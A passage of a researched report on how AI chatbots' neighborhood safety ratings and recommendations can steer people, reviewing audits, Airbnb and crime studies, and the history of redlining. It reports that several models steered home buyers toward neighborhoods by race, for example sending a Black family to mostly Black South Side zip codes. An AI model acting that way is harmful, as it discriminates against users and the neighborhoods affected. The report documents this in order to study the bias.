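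The models often recommended different neighborhoods depending on the buyer's race. In Los Angeles, when the question specified only the buyer's race, Mistral Large's recommendations to Black buyers correlated at 0.90 with the share of Black residents, and GPT-4o's at 0.60. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were given the same request from a family that valued safety, with the family described as Black, White, Hispanic or of unspecified race. They sent the Black family to mostly Black zip codes on the South Side, many with low incomes and high unemployment, and sent the other three mostly to the North Side.

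The pattern isn't uniform, though. The researchers tested seven models in four cities, with three racial groups and three kinds of question, and list statistically significant results for 63 of the 252 combinations. Chance alone would produce about 13, so steering is real, but the test didn't detect it in the other three-quarters. In 50 of the 63, models steered buyers toward their own racial group, and in 13 away from it. Most of the 13 come from Houston, where several models directed Hispanic buyers away from Hispanic zip codes. Gemini 2.0 Flash has significant results in Chicago and Los Angeles but none in Houston or New York, so an audit of one city can miss steering in another. When buyers gave only a budget and a maximum commute, steering mostly disappeared outside Houston. Vague wishes such as "community" seem to leave more room for a model's output to depend on assumptions about what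 a person of a given race would like.

Samad and colleagues ran older models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 2, with web access switched off. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) provides the best evidence for 2026 models. It tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Lo invented 150 New York renters, gave the models 120 real apartment listings for each, and asked for recommendations, changing only cues about the renter's identity. Of 48 planned comparisons, 47 showed no effect. The exception was a small difference in favor of renters who disclosed a housing voucher. The models recommended apartments in similar kinds of neighborhoods whoever was asking, and none refused to answer.

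That is good news for tools that rank a fixed list of apartments by rent and commute. The result may be due as much to the task as to the newer models, because a model given a renter's needs and 120 listings has little to guess. Lo cautions that the result doesn't extend to open-ended search. If an app first asks a model which neighborhoods might suit a renter and then ranks the apartments there, the steering could happen before the ranking starts, and a test like Lo's would not detect it.

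### Forced answers and open questions

Almost all of these results come from questions that demand a short answer in a fixed form, which is not how people usually talk to chatbots. The sharpest dispute about this is over the largest such audit, *The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026), which sent GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions between March and May 2025. Each question asked the model to choose between two places on one of 311 qualities, some factual-sounding ("safer") and some insulting ("smellier"), with the instruction "You have to pick one". The places were countries, states, cities, and neighborhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. The audit asked about each pair in both orders. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose the other place both times. For New York's 73 neighborhoods, that took 5,256 questions per quality.

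When asked which neighborhood has more beautiful people, the model favored areas with more White or wealthier residents in all three cities. Its rankings for "ignorant" and "smelly" were roughly the reverse. Kerche and colleagues judged these patterns from maps without calculating how closely they follow race or income, and their published neighborhood example is about looks, not safety. The audit's findings on refusals are more relevant to safety. In comparisons between countries, the model refused or contradicted itself most often when the question insulted people's bodies or characters, and safety was among the topics where it did so least. The researchers suspect that developers train models to avoid personal insults but not judgments about whole societies. A model trained this way would refuse to call a neighborhood's residents stupid but would still tell a visitor that the neighborhood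 is dangerous.

In Axios' *What ChatGPT thinks about San Francisco*, OpenAI objected that forced choices don't show how people typically use ChatGPT and that older models don't show how current ones behave. Both objections also apply to the study by Nguyen and Lin, who told the models to reply with a number "and nothing else".

Kerche and colleagues concede that forcing a model to choose suppresses nuance and may hide the effects of work to reduce bias. When they asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world without forcing a choice, it gave a long answer with several criteria. Similarly, AlgorithmWatch's *Never tell an AI you're from Naples* reports that current models won't say where people are most intelligent, but will choose when asked to pick between Paris and Berlin. However, a company that builds a safety score into a booking site needs a number or a ranking, so its software will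 force the model to give one, as the researchers did. Travelers also force a choice when they ask which of two hotels is in the safer area.

So far, only informal tests have checked whether an open question brings a gentler answer. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Can AI help homebuyers find the right neighborhood?* describes one by Elizabeth Delmelle, a city planning scholar at the University of Pennsylvania. She asked ChatGPT whether Kensington in Philadelphia was a good place to raise small children, and it said no, at least for most of the area. For West Philadelphia, it answered "it depends" and gave precise limits, such as not going beyond 51st Street. A Reddit thread on Kensington that Delmelle had read that morning contained a range of views, including that the area varies from block to block. When she added that the family was Black, ChatGPT recommended Kingsessing, part of which it had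 just advised against, as a majority-Black neighborhood with a rich community life. It also now described Kensington as a fine option.

This conversation shows that ChatGPT, asked in ordinary language, can draw a line on the map and tell a family to stay on one side of it. The line also changed with race, as it did for the Chicago family in the audit by Samad and colleagues. This was only one conversation, on a borrowed account, so it can't show how often ChatGPT gives such answers. Delmelle has since begun asking Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini how people on sites like Reddit see Chicago's neighborhoods, to compare the answers with house prices, according to Harvard's notice of a talk on the preliminary findings.

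OpenAI's complaint about older models is harder to assess because its statement to Axios included no measurements of newer ones. DeepSeek V4, the only 2026 model in Nguyen and Lin's set, had the widest gap between matched neighborhoods, which suggests that newer models do not necessarily treat neighborhoods more equally. The 2026 models treated Lo's renters nearly equally, but the renters supplied their own list. No audit has yet tested the current flagship models across many cities on the question "which areas should I avoid?"

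Such an audit would also have to account for web search, because a chatbot that searches the web can base its answer on another site's rating. When the radio site Montana Talks asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, for the safest neighborhood in Billings, the answer cited CrimeGrade and NeighborhoodScout, two sites that publish crime ratings. A resident who disputes the chatbot's answer would first have to get those sites to change their ratings.

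Answers to open-ended questions can also keep people away from a neighborhood, even when they contain no warning. A model asked for places to eat may leave out a neighborhood's restaurants. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) found this by checking three models' suggestions against real venues.

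## How ratings and recommendations move visitors and money

When models leave a restaurant out of their answers, the number of customers it loses depends on how consistently they omit it and how many diners follow their suggestions. The best evidence on how people respond to signs of danger comes from older sources: Airbnb reviews, crime records and the news.

### Restaurants that models never name

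Chen and colleagues sent five models nearly a million restaurant questions covering 304 neighborhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Two of the models were from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Meta. For each neighborhood, the researchers invented 320 people of different ages, incomes and sexes, both locals and tourists, and asked for ten places to eat within five kilometers.

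On average, 31.1% of the names matched no real venue in the area, and a model never mentioned 94.2% of the venues that did exist. Much of the second figure is due to the limit of ten venues per answer, since a circle that wide in a big city can hold thousands of restaurants. The researchers therefore ran a second version, giving the model 100 real venues drawn at random from the same circle and telling it to pick ten. The invented names almost disappeared, but on average 41.5% of the venues on a list never came up for any of the 320 people. If a model had picked at random each time, practically every venue would have appeared at least once.

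A venue's Yelp rating had little to do with whether the models named it, so they don't seem to be just leaving out bad restaurants, as a good adviser would. The number of Yelp reviews mattered far more, with a coefficient about fourteen times as large. Venues with more visitors and higher prices also came up more often. The models seem to favor places that people have written about a lot, whether or not they liked them.

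All five models missed the same 18.8% of the venues. If their omissions had been independent, that figure would have been 2.0%. So, as with the safety ratings, a second chatbot is a poor check on the first. Newer models did only slightly better on the open question. GPT-4o-mini left out 97.7% of real venues, and OpenAI's much more recent GPT-6 Luna left out 91.1%. Letting GPT-6 Luna search the web didn't reduce the omissions, and in three of the five cities it increased them.

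In the study, a neighborhood's median income did not predict how many of its venues the models left out, in either version of the test. Income might still matter indirectly, since the analysis held the number of Yelp reviews constant and poorer areas may have fewer of them. The study was also a weak test of whether chatbots hide poor neighborhoods. Every question named a neighborhood, so the study did not measure whether a model asked about Chicago as a whole would skip the South Side. Each neighborhood's figure also covers a circle with a five-kilometer radius, an area larger than Manhattan, so it includes a good deal of the surrounding city.

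### How omission would shift trade

Chen and colleagues went on to estimate what these gaps could do to restaurants. From phone location data they worked out each venue's share of the actual visits in its neighborhood, and from the models' answers its share of the recommendations. Then they supposed that a fraction of dining decisions, written α, switched from people's existing habits to the model's suggestions:

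change in visits = α × (share of recommendations − share of actual visits) × all visits in the neighborhood

Suppose people make 10,000 restaurant visits a month in a neighborhood, 300 of them to one café, and α is 10%. If the model never names the café, its monthly visits change by 0.10 × (0 − 0.03) × 10,000 = −30, a loss of 10%. Every venue that the model never names loses the same 10%. A restaurant with 3% of the visits but 8% of the recommendations gains 50 visits. No venue can lose more than 10% of its visits, but a small one can gain much more than that. A bar with 10 visits a month and 5% of the recommendations would gain 49.

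The 10% is an assumption. The effect is proportional to α, so if only 5% of decisions followed the model, every gain and loss would halve. By February 2026 about half of American adults used AI chatbots, but that figure doesn't measure α, because people can ask a chatbot for ideas and then go to their usual place.

The formula also assumes that people who follow the model's advice are spread evenly across venues, which is unlikely because tourists have more reason to ask than regulars do. If tourists make up 60% of a café's customers and a third of them follow a chatbot that never names it, the café loses 20% of its trade, while a diner that serves mostly locals loses little. The models also recommended places to tourists that were more expensive, less visited and farther from the center of the neighborhood than those they recommended to residents with the same income.

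The simulation converts shifted visits into money by multiplying them by the typical spend at each venue. With α at 10%, the average independent restaurant gains about $14,300 a year, while the average McDonald's loses about $42,400. The average fast food outlet loses about $13,500, and the average café about $3,900. This should ease concerns that chatbots will send everybody to the big chains, but it would hurt people who depend on cheap food if the outlets that sell it close.

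But the simulation can't show a neighborhood losing visitors, because it is built so that every visit one restaurant loses goes to another in the same neighborhood. A warning to avoid the whole area would take visits out of the neighborhood. Estimating that loss requires evidence of what people do when they read that a place is dangerous.

### Warnings in Airbnb reviews

Culotta, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reviews on Airbnb*, studied 4.8 million guest reviews from Atlanta, Chicago, Los Angeles, New Orleans and New York, written between July 2015 and December 2019. They searched for words such as "unsafe" near words such as "neighborhood" and found that about one review in 400 raised a concern about safety around the property. In a sample they checked by hand, 78% of the matches were real safety concerns. The second most common match, after "unsafe", was "homeless", so some of these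 reviews probably record discomfort at seeing poverty more than any danger, a problem SketchFactor's pins also had.

The researchers compared each listing with itself before and after its first such review, controlling for anything that affected its whole zip code that month. Occupancy fell by 1.45% and the average nightly price by 1.47%. The average listing with a warning had about 18.6 booked nights a month at $134, so a host would lose roughly $72 a month out of $2,490. The true loss may be somewhat larger, because the researchers measured occupancy as the logarithm of one plus the occupancy rate, which understates the percentage drop. For a listing booked two-thirds of the time, the estimate implies about 3.6% fewer nights, which would bring the host's loss to about $125 a month.

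Hosts whose listings attract such reviews might differ from other hosts in ways that hurt their business anyway. To check this, Culotta and colleagues matched 1,566 listings that received a warning with 3,132 similar ones that never did. In this comparison, occupancy fell more, by 2.7%, and price fell less, by 0.7%. The drop in occupancy also grew over time, from about 2% in the first three months to 3.7% after a year, although newer reviews would by then have pushed the warning down the page. One possible reason is that Airbnb's ranking shows these listings to fewer people.

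A single review had more effect when travelers had fewer others to read. A warning cut occupancy by 1.6% in listings with 13 or fewer reviews and by 0.8% in listings with more. A chatbot's warning could have a larger effect, since it may be the only opinion the traveler gets. But someone reading Airbnb reviews is often close to booking and has money at stake, so they may read more carefully than someone asking a chatbot in passing.

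After adjusting for changes across the whole zip code, the researchers found no detectable loss to a listing when others within 0.3 miles received warnings. Guests may not connect one listing's reviews with nearby listings. But the adjustment would also remove any damage that spread evenly over the zip code, so the researchers can't rule out the area-wide harm that a neighborhood rating might cause.

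### Reading about danger and experiencing it

Guests who wrote a warning reacted far more strongly than guests who read one. The researchers matched 2,252 warning writers with similar guests who had never written one, and found that the writers made about 60% fewer bookings in the five cities afterwards. The researchers couldn't see bookings, so they counted later reviews instead, and a guest who kept traveling but stopped writing reviews would look like one who had left. When the warning writers did book again, they tended to choose zip codes with less recorded crime.

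About a fifth of the guests who wrote warnings had stayed somewhere an earlier guest had warned about. Their later bookings still fell by 52%, a drop that was not significantly different from that of the other writers. Either they hadn't read the earlier warning or it hadn't prepared them for what they found.

Most guests who ignore a warning have nothing to report. At listings with at least one warning, only about 3% of reviews mentioned danger nearby. Guests who do have a bad time may stop using the site without sharing what they learned.

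The warnings still contain some information about crime, but a single review is a much poorer guide to a neighborhood than several years of reviews. The monthly number of warnings in a zip code had almost no relation to its recorded crime per resident, with a correlation of 0.04. When the researchers added up the warnings over time and ranked the zip codes within each city, the correlation with the crime ranking rose to 0.58. It was stronger in low-income and minority areas, and it grew there over the years.

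### Hiding, highlighting and removing

In December 2019 Airbnb announced that it might remove review content about "circumstances entirely outside of another's control", which could include the neighborhood. Hosts had complained about such reviews, and Culotta and colleagues suggest that Airbnb may also have doubted their accuracy or wanted to be fairer to hosts in poor areas. They found no sign in their data, which run to the end of 2020, that Airbnb enforced the rule systematically, though some guests complained that their comments on the neighborhood had disappeared, including one who had called the area "pretty sketchy".

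The researchers modeled how travelers choose between Airbnb homes, hotels and VRBO, a competing rental site, then simulated several policies to see who would gain from each. The table shows how each policy would change the existing situation if hosts kept their prices the same. The benefit to guests is what a stay is worth to them beyond what they pay, which economists call consumer surplus.

| Simulated policy | Benefit to guests | Value of Airbnb bookings | Listings with a warning | Bookings in low-income areas | Bookings in high-income areas |
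|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide warnings, guests don't notice | −1.2% | +0.3% | +8.1% | +0.6% | +0.2% |
| Hide warnings, guests assume a typical risk | −1.0% | −0.05% | +6.6% | +0.2% | −0.2% |
| Highlight warnings | +9.8% | −2.7% | −94.5% | −5.9% | −0.7% |
| Remove listings with any warning | −5.0% | −2.9% | −100% | −6.2% | −0.8% |
| Remove listings with two or more warnings | −1.2% | −1.5% | −39.5% | −3.1% | −0.5% |

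Airbnb profits from hiding warnings about listings only if guests don't realize it is doing so. If they do, they become a little suspicious of every listing, and some book elsewhere. Removing listings with warnings hurts both guests and Airbnb because guests have fewer places to choose from, and nothing would have happened to them at many of the removed ones. When Airbnb highlights the warnings or removes those listings, hosts without warnings, hotels and VRBO gain.

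Highlighting looks by far the best for guests, but that result rests on the strong assumption that every reader would react to a warning as strongly as the guests who had written one. This made the dislike of such listings more than 35 times as strong as it is among ordinary readers. The researchers also treated this stronger reaction as the true harm of staying there. Yet nearly all reviews of these listings mention no danger. If most guests do have a pleasant stay, the simulation overstates how much highlighting would help them, and the 94.5% drop in bookings would fall on hosts whose guests mostly had nothing to complain about.

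The losses fall mainly on low-income areas because the warnings cluster there, even if a rule treats every warning alike. In zip codes with incomes below the city's median, 6% to 7% of listings had a warning in a typical month, compared with 2% to 3% in richer ones. Highlighting would also cut bookings more in zip codes with an above-median share of minority residents (5.2%) than in the others (1.7%). After a warning, an individual listing's occupancy dropped slightly more in rich and white zip codes, perhaps because guests there hadn't expected trouble.

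One version of the highlighting simulation comes closer to what a chatbot does when it warns about an area, because it assumes guests become as wary of listings near a warned one as of the warned listing itself. Bookings then fall by 9.1% in low-income areas and 4.1% in high-income ones, and listings without warnings also see a slight drop. This is the researchers' extreme case, and the measured effect on neighboring listings was close to zero.

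### How crime changes where people shop

Airbnb's guests were choosing where to sleep, but the café and the shops depend on people stopping by. Researchers can now use phone location data to measure whether danger keeps those people away.

Fe and Sanfelice (2022), in *How bad is crime for business?*, followed 14,893 shops, restaurants and entertainment venues in Chicago from January 2017 to September 2019. A simple comparison is misleading because thieves go where the crowds are, so places with more property crime have more customers. The researchers instead compared each small area, typically home to about 1,200 people, with its immediate neighbors in the same month and with itself over the same year. They also adjusted for how busy the area had been the month before.

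With those adjustments, one more property crime near a venue meant about 1.1 fewer visits there the following month, and one more crime on the street meant about three fewer. The average venue had 315 visits a month. These counts include only people whose phones were in the data, so the number of real customers lost is probably several times higher. Crimes inside homes had no significant effect, which suggests that the drop came from customers reacting to crime they might see or suffer themselves, not from a general decline of the area. Customers who still came stayed as long as before. Evening and night-time visits were more sensitive to crime than daytime ones, so a business with late hours, like the invented café, would be among the more exposed.

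Violent crime had no significant effect across the city as a whole, though customers did respond to it in high-crime neighborhoods. It is rarer than theft, so its effect is harder to detect. Still, Nguyen and Lin found a different pattern in language models, whose Chicago ratings followed homicide. If shoppers in a fairly quiet area take little notice of a killing some streets away, a chatbot that lowers the area's rating because of it could give them a new reason to stay away. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

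Shops don't necessarily close when visits fall. Fe and Sanfelice review earlier studies that disagree on this. One found no significant effect of violence on business closures, while another linked higher crime to both failures and relocations. Businesses may stay open by changing their hours or prices, but this can still leave the street darker.

A frightening event can reduce visits to nearby places for months. Cuellar and Jung (2025), in *Mass Shootings, Community Mobility, and the Relocation of Economic Activity*, studied how 42 American mass shootings between 2018 and 2022 affected visits to about 153,000 places within five miles. They left out shootings that arose from robbery, gang activity or domestic violence, so the events were close to unpredictable. Visits to the nearer half of these places fell and mostly stayed down for the 20 weeks of the study period. In the fifth week, each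 place lost about six visits, for a total of almost half a million. Visits to the farther half dipped at first, then rose above their old level from about the sixth week.

Total visits across the five miles often stayed close to their starting level, so people were still going out, but to other places. This shift could have happened even if the street had not become more dangerous, since a mass shooting of this kind is weak evidence that another will happen at the same spot. Places with many competitors lost the most visits, while daycare centers, which are harder to replace than a café near a station, showed no significant change.

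More ordinary gun violence also keeps visitors away. *New data shows gun violence drives major declines in neighborhood foot traffic* (Herrick, 2026), a University of California, Santa Barbara article, describes a study by Karl Vachuska and Masoud Movahed. They compared neighborhoods in the four weeks before and after some 30,000 gun incidents with similar neighborhoods that had none. They estimate that non-fatal shootings reduced visitors to the affected neighborhoods by about 5.6 million in the weeks that followed, and shootings with one death by about 3.3 million. The declines were steepest in majority Black and majority Hispanic neighborhoods, and White visitors cut back most on visits to mostly Black ones.

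Cuellar and Jung, by contrast, found the strongest reaction in places that had been safer before. Both results can be true, because a mass shooting shocks people anywhere, especially where nobody expected one, while a single shooting in a Black neighborhood may confirm what some outsiders already believed about it. If so, bad news that fits a neighborhood's stigma would drive away more visitors than the same news would elsewhere.

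### The event or the coverage

In all these studies, a fall in visits after a robbery could be a response to the higher risk or to hearing about the robbery. The distinction matters for avoidance advice, which changes what people hear while the risk stays the same.

A few findings suggest that what people hear matters. Visits shifted more after mass shootings when more articles appeared online in the following week, though worse shootings also get more coverage. Grocery spending in the six months after a school shooting fell by 2.4% in liberal counties and 1.3% in conservative ones, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *School Shootings Leave Lasting Economic Impacts on Local Communities, New Study Shows*. The study's researchers suggest that the two groups may see public safety and gun violence differently.

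*How Big is the Media Multiplier?* (Besley, Fetzer and Mueller, 2023) uses monthly Mastercard data on what visitors from 114 countries spent in Egypt, Israel, Morocco, Tunisia and Turkey between 2010 and 2016. It also uses software to identify reports of violence in more than 450,000 news articles from 57 of the visitors' home countries. Newspapers in different countries covered the same attacks in Tunisia very differently. After violence there increased in 2013, spending by visitors from countries with heavy coverage fell more than spending by visitors from countries with little coverage, and recovered only slowly.

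The economists used such differences to estimate a model in which some travelers judge a country's danger only by what they see in the news. In this model, persistent coverage can more than triple the economic effect of an attack. If every potential visitor came to see a country as dangerous, card activity there would fall by nearly 60%, and the coverage would account for more than two-thirds of the drop. These are upper limits. For the actual events of 2011 to 2016, the model attributes about $12 billion of a $38 billion loss to news coverage, a little under a third.

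The size of the effect won't carry over to a neighborhood, because a vacation abroad is easier to cancel than a walk to a restaurant, and residents know their city better than foreigners know Tunisia. But the comparison shows that information alone can cost a place a lot of money when the danger is the same for everyone. Travelers who ask a chatbot about a city they have never visited are in much the same position as the tourists who relied on their newspapers.

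Besley and colleagues also found that each attack does more harm to a country that rarely makes the news for anything else, because reports about elections, sports or business dilute the reports of violence. If the same is true within a city, a shooting does less harm to a downtown that also appears in the news for its concerts and new restaurants than to a residential neighborhood that outsiders read about only after a shooting.

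## Redlining and the dispute over what the maps caused

American mortgage lenders avoided whole neighborhoods for decades, partly because of official ratings. This practice, known as redlining, is the best-studied case of what a bad rating might do to a place in the long run. Economists and historians agree that lenders refused credit to Black neighborhoods on a huge scale, but they disagree about how much of those neighborhoods' later decline the ratings caused and which agency's ratings mattered.

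### The salesmen's map and the lenders' maps

Private companies were rating neighborhoods before the federal government did. In the 1920s the Curtis Publishing Company, which sold magazines door to door, began making maps that told its salesmen where to go, a practice Hill calls bluelining in *Before Redlining and Beyond*. A 1932 company report describes a manager who was told to work the better residential areas, colored red and yellow, and to stay out of the blue ones, where most residents were Black or spoke a foreign language. Curtis classified areas partly by newspaper and magazine circulation. If its salesmen never called in a blue area, the next survey would probably find low circulation there, and the area would stay blue. Hill gives no measurements of such a feedback loop.

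In 1933, during the Depression, the federal government set up the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a temporary agency that bought troubled mortgages and gave the borrowers easier terms. By June 1936 it had refinanced about a million loans, which left it with a large stake in house prices. Between 1935 and 1940 its staff surveyed more than 200 cities, consulted local brokers and lenders, and mapped neighborhoods with grades from A to D.

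Green A areas were new and in demand. The HOLC compared blue B areas to a 1935 automobile, "still good, but not what the people are buying today". Yellow C areas were aging or faced "infiltration of a lower grade population". Red D areas had already gone through the changes under way in C areas, so a C grade was a forecast that the neighborhood would become a D.

Race was one of the grounds for a low grade. Surveyors in Tacoma, Washington, wrote that one red area "might be classed as a 'low yellow' area" if not for its Black and "low class Foreign" families. In a sample covering nine of the ten largest American cities, Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023) found in *The HOLC Maps* that more than 95% of Black homeowners lived in red (D) areas, although 92% of the homeowners in those areas were white.

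Race may have influenced where the lines were drawn less than this suggests. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues looked for clusters of Black households just inside D borders, where mapmakers might have moved the line to include them. They estimated that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4% to 20% of the concentration of Black households in D areas. Most Black families lived well inside districts that met the HOLC's criteria for high risk anyway, which the researchers attributed to earlier discrimination in jobs, schools and housing. A rating can therefore describe a place accurately and still pass on the effects of that discrimination.

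The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934, instead insured private lenders against default. In return, lenders had to offer lower interest rates, smaller down payments and longer terms. By 1949 the FHA was insuring the mortgages on a third of newly built homes. The law allowed it to insure only "economically sound" loans, and it interpreted this as ruling out neighborhoods whose racial mix might change. Its 1936 manual stated that for a neighborhood to stay stable, "properties shall continue to be occupied by the same social and racial classes".

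### How a forecast of decline could come true

Suppose a family in the 1930s has saved $1,000 and wants a $5,000 house. If a bank will lend 80% of the price, they can buy it. If the bank will lend only half the price on that street, they can afford only a $2,000 house, so the seller must find a richer buyer or accept less. Say the house sells for $3,500. The neighbor, who borrowed $4,000 against an identical house, now owes more than it is worth. A new roof would cost $600 and might add $300 to the price, so the neighbor patches the old one. A few years later an appraiser finds leaking roofs and falling prices, as the street's rating had predicted.

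*The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) cites research for most of these steps. Tighter credit lowers house prices, owners are much less likely to maintain homes worth less than the cost of replacing them, and rented housing wears out faster than owner-occupied housing. Some families who couldn't get a mortgage signed sales contracts under which they owned nothing until the last payment, and a single default could cost them everything they had put in.

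The FHA had some grounds for its forecast. In *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021) accept later evidence that property values did fall when Black families moved into white neighborhoods, because of white hostility. They add that this pattern began long before the FHA existed, but that the FHA's refusals probably made it worse. On that account, the forecast was partly self-confirming, since it was right to begin with and became more accurate because the FHA acted on it.

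### Comparing the two sides of a border

To measure the effect, Aaronson and colleagues overlaid census data from 1910 to 2010 on the maps of 149 cities and compared quarter-mile-wide strips on either side of each border. People who live a few blocks apart have similar access to jobs, shops and trains, so differences between them should come from something else.

But the two sides already differed before the maps were drawn. In 1910 the Black share of residents was about 2.5 percentage points higher on the D side of D–C borders than on the C side, and by 1930 the gap was 6.2 points. A plain comparison would attribute this existing trend to the map. In *Pockets of Poverty* (2016), Appel and Nickerson compared adjacent areas and found that home prices in 1990 were 4.8% lower in redlined neighborhoods. Aaronson and colleagues object that this design assumes the two sides started out equal.

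They dealt with the problem in two ways. First, they laid a grid over each city and looked for lines where the HOLC had drawn no border, giving the most weight to those whose two sides had been diverging before 1930 in the same way as the two sides of real borders. They used these lines to estimate what would have happened without a map. Second, they singled out the real borders that were least likely to exist according to their statistical model, reasoning that surveyors had often drawn these just to close a shape. The table gives the gap in the Black share of residents between the D side and the C side, in percentage points.

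| Year | All D–C borders | Comparison lines | Least likely borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 1930 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| 1950 | 10.1 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 1970 | 11.3 | −0.7 | 9.1 |
| 1990 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 2010 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Between 1930 and 1970, the gap at the real borders widened by 5.1 points while the gap at the comparison lines narrowed by 6.0, for an estimated effect of 11.1 points. More than half of that estimate depends on the assumption that the real gaps would also have narrowed without the maps. That assumption may be wrong, because a line on an arbitrary grid may show a gap in 1930 partly by chance and lose it later, while surveyors who knew the city may have drawn their lines where the difference was going to last. The least likely borders are better evidence because they started with almost no gap and had one of 9.1 points by 1970.

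House values changed in a similar way. At the real borders, values on the D side were about 16% lower than on the C side in 1930 and about 27% lower in 1980, but less than 3% lower by 2010. At the comparison lines, the gap was close to zero from 1950 to 1980.

The maps also seem to have hurt yellow (C) areas next to blue (B) ones, where hardly any Black families lived in 1930. By 1950 home ownership was about 5.5 percentage points lower on the yellow side, and in 2010 it was 7 points lower, or 3.5 points at the borders least likely to have been drawn. Aaronson and colleagues suggest that this may be because lenders already avoided most red (D) areas, so they learned more from a yellow grade than from a red one. If that is right, a warning may do the most damage to places with middling reputations.

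Krimmel (2018) compared redlined census tracts with neighboring yellow ones and found that the redlined tracts lost a great deal of housing relative to the yellow tracts between 1940 and 1970. Aaronson and colleagues, citing an earlier version of that study, put the relative loss at 20%.

All of this could still reflect good forecasting, since the brokers who advised the HOLC may have known which blocks would decline. To test this, Aaronson and colleagues used the HOLC's rule that only cities of at least 40,000 people got a map. They compared 27 mapped cities that had between 40,000 and 50,000 residents in 1930 with 26 unmapped ones that had between 30,000 and 40,000, where brokers presumably had just as much foresight. Between 1930 and 1980, home ownership rose from 48% to 55% in the mapped cities and from 46% to 58% in the others, so it rose five points less in the mapped cities. House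 values and rents also grew more slowly there. When the researchers repeated the comparison around a cutoff of 25,000, which had no significance for the HOLC, three of the four outcomes showed no such divergence, and the fourth, home ownership, moved the opposite way.

Even on these estimates, the maps explain less than half of the difference between whole D and C neighborhoods. For 1950 to 1980, Aaronson and colleagues attribute 15% to 30% of the gaps in home ownership and in the Black share of residents to the maps, and 40% of the gap in house values.

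### The case that the maps came too late

Fishback, Rose and colleagues point out that the HOLC had already made about 90% of its loans when it began mapping in 1935, so the maps can't have guided its lending. The maps could have done harm only if someone else used them.

It is unclear whether private lenders ever saw the HOLC's maps, which the agency treated as confidential and made few copies of. A Chicago real estate official once wrote to the head of the survey hoping to "borrow" a map when the head wasn't looking. Aaronson and colleagues quote the letter as a sign that maps leaked, while Fishback, Rose and colleagues lean toward reading it as evidence that the HOLC wasn't sharing them. Some lenders hardly needed a copy, though, since eight of the 14 people who reviewed the map of Cleveland's county worked for local lenders or appraisers.

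The FHA received copies of the HOLC maps at some point between 1937 and 1940. It was hard to check whether the maps changed the agency's behavior because the FHA destroyed its neighborhood ratings after a lawsuit in 1969. Fishback, Rose and colleagues instead searched county land records in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro, where they found more than 16,000 loans that the HOLC had made or the FHA had insured.

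The HOLC and the FHA treated Black borrowers in the same cities very differently. In Greensboro, Black families made up 22.9% of homeowners in 1930 and 21.5% of the HOLC's borrowers. The FHA had insured one loan to a Black borrower there by April 1940, although the city had about 1,300 Black homeowners. It insured none in Peoria and 25 in Baltimore, where the HOLC had made hundreds. The researchers also found an FHA map of Greensboro on which somebody had drawn a red pencil line through the middle of the city. Nearly every FHA-insured loan was on one side of it.

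The FHA began insuring loans in these cities in the spring of 1935, two or three years before the HOLC finished its maps of them. From the start, it insured very few loans in areas that the HOLC would later color red, and the pattern hardly changed once the maps were ready. The FHA had its own information, including a study of Peoria's housing, published in January 1935, that covered all 1,167 of the city's blocks.

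Eleven of the FHA's Black borrowers in Baltimore lived in Morgan Park, a suburban-style neighborhood with only 26 Black homeowners. A Black college had developed it, and its deeds barred white residents. The FHA would evidently insure mortgages for some Black families, as long as segregation looked permanent.

This is strong evidence about who lent where, but it covers three cities, chosen because their land records were online, and it ends in 1940, so it doesn't show what happened to the neighborhoods afterwards. The researchers also softened their conclusion. In the 2021 working paper, Fishback and colleagues wrote that the maps had "little effect" on where either agency's mortgages went, but in the journal version (2022) they called the ways the maps could have affected lending "likely quite limited".

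### What remains in dispute

Both sides accept that the HOLC's grades took race into account, that its borders followed existing differences, and that the FHA shut out most Black neighborhoods. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, which employs economists on both sides, published a brief for each in 2022. *New Data on Thousands of U.S. Neighborhoods Shows Direct Impact of Redlining* appeared in February. *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* followed in April and argues that the FHA's red lines were probably "far more impactful" than the HOLC's.

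The two positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In Chicago, the one city where researchers can compare the HOLC's map with the FHA's, about 82% of the population lived in areas with the same grade on both. Where the lines coincide, a comparison across the border measures the combined effect of both agencies. Aaronson and colleagues could therefore be right that a bad grade harmed a neighborhood even if nobody outside the government saw the HOLC's map.

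The comparison of small cities is harder to fit into the FHA account, because the FHA worked in cities with and without HOLC maps. But the sample is small, and there is another possible explanation, which neither side has tested. From 1942 the FHA could use census figures for every block in cities of more than 50,000 people, and some of the mapped cities may have grown past that size by 1940 while the smaller, unmapped ones had not.

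Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024), in *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*, used the same population cutoff but compared neighborhoods instead of whole cities. They trained a machine-learning model on census data to draw HOLC-style maps, and it correctly graded more than 90% of neighborhoods outside its training data. They then used it to identify the areas of unmapped cities that would have been graded red. By 1940, areas that were actually graded red had substantially lower property values and a moderately higher share of Black residents than these comparison areas. The loss of value, most of it in historically Black neighborhoods, lasted until the early 1980s, and they found no effect today.

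Hynsjö and Perdoni describe this as a middle position. Its weak point is how quickly property values would have had to fall. The HOLC drew the maps between 1935 and 1939, and a large drop by 1940 is surprisingly fast when so few copies existed. Either word of the grades spread quickly, or mapped and unmapped cities differed in some way that the model did not account for.

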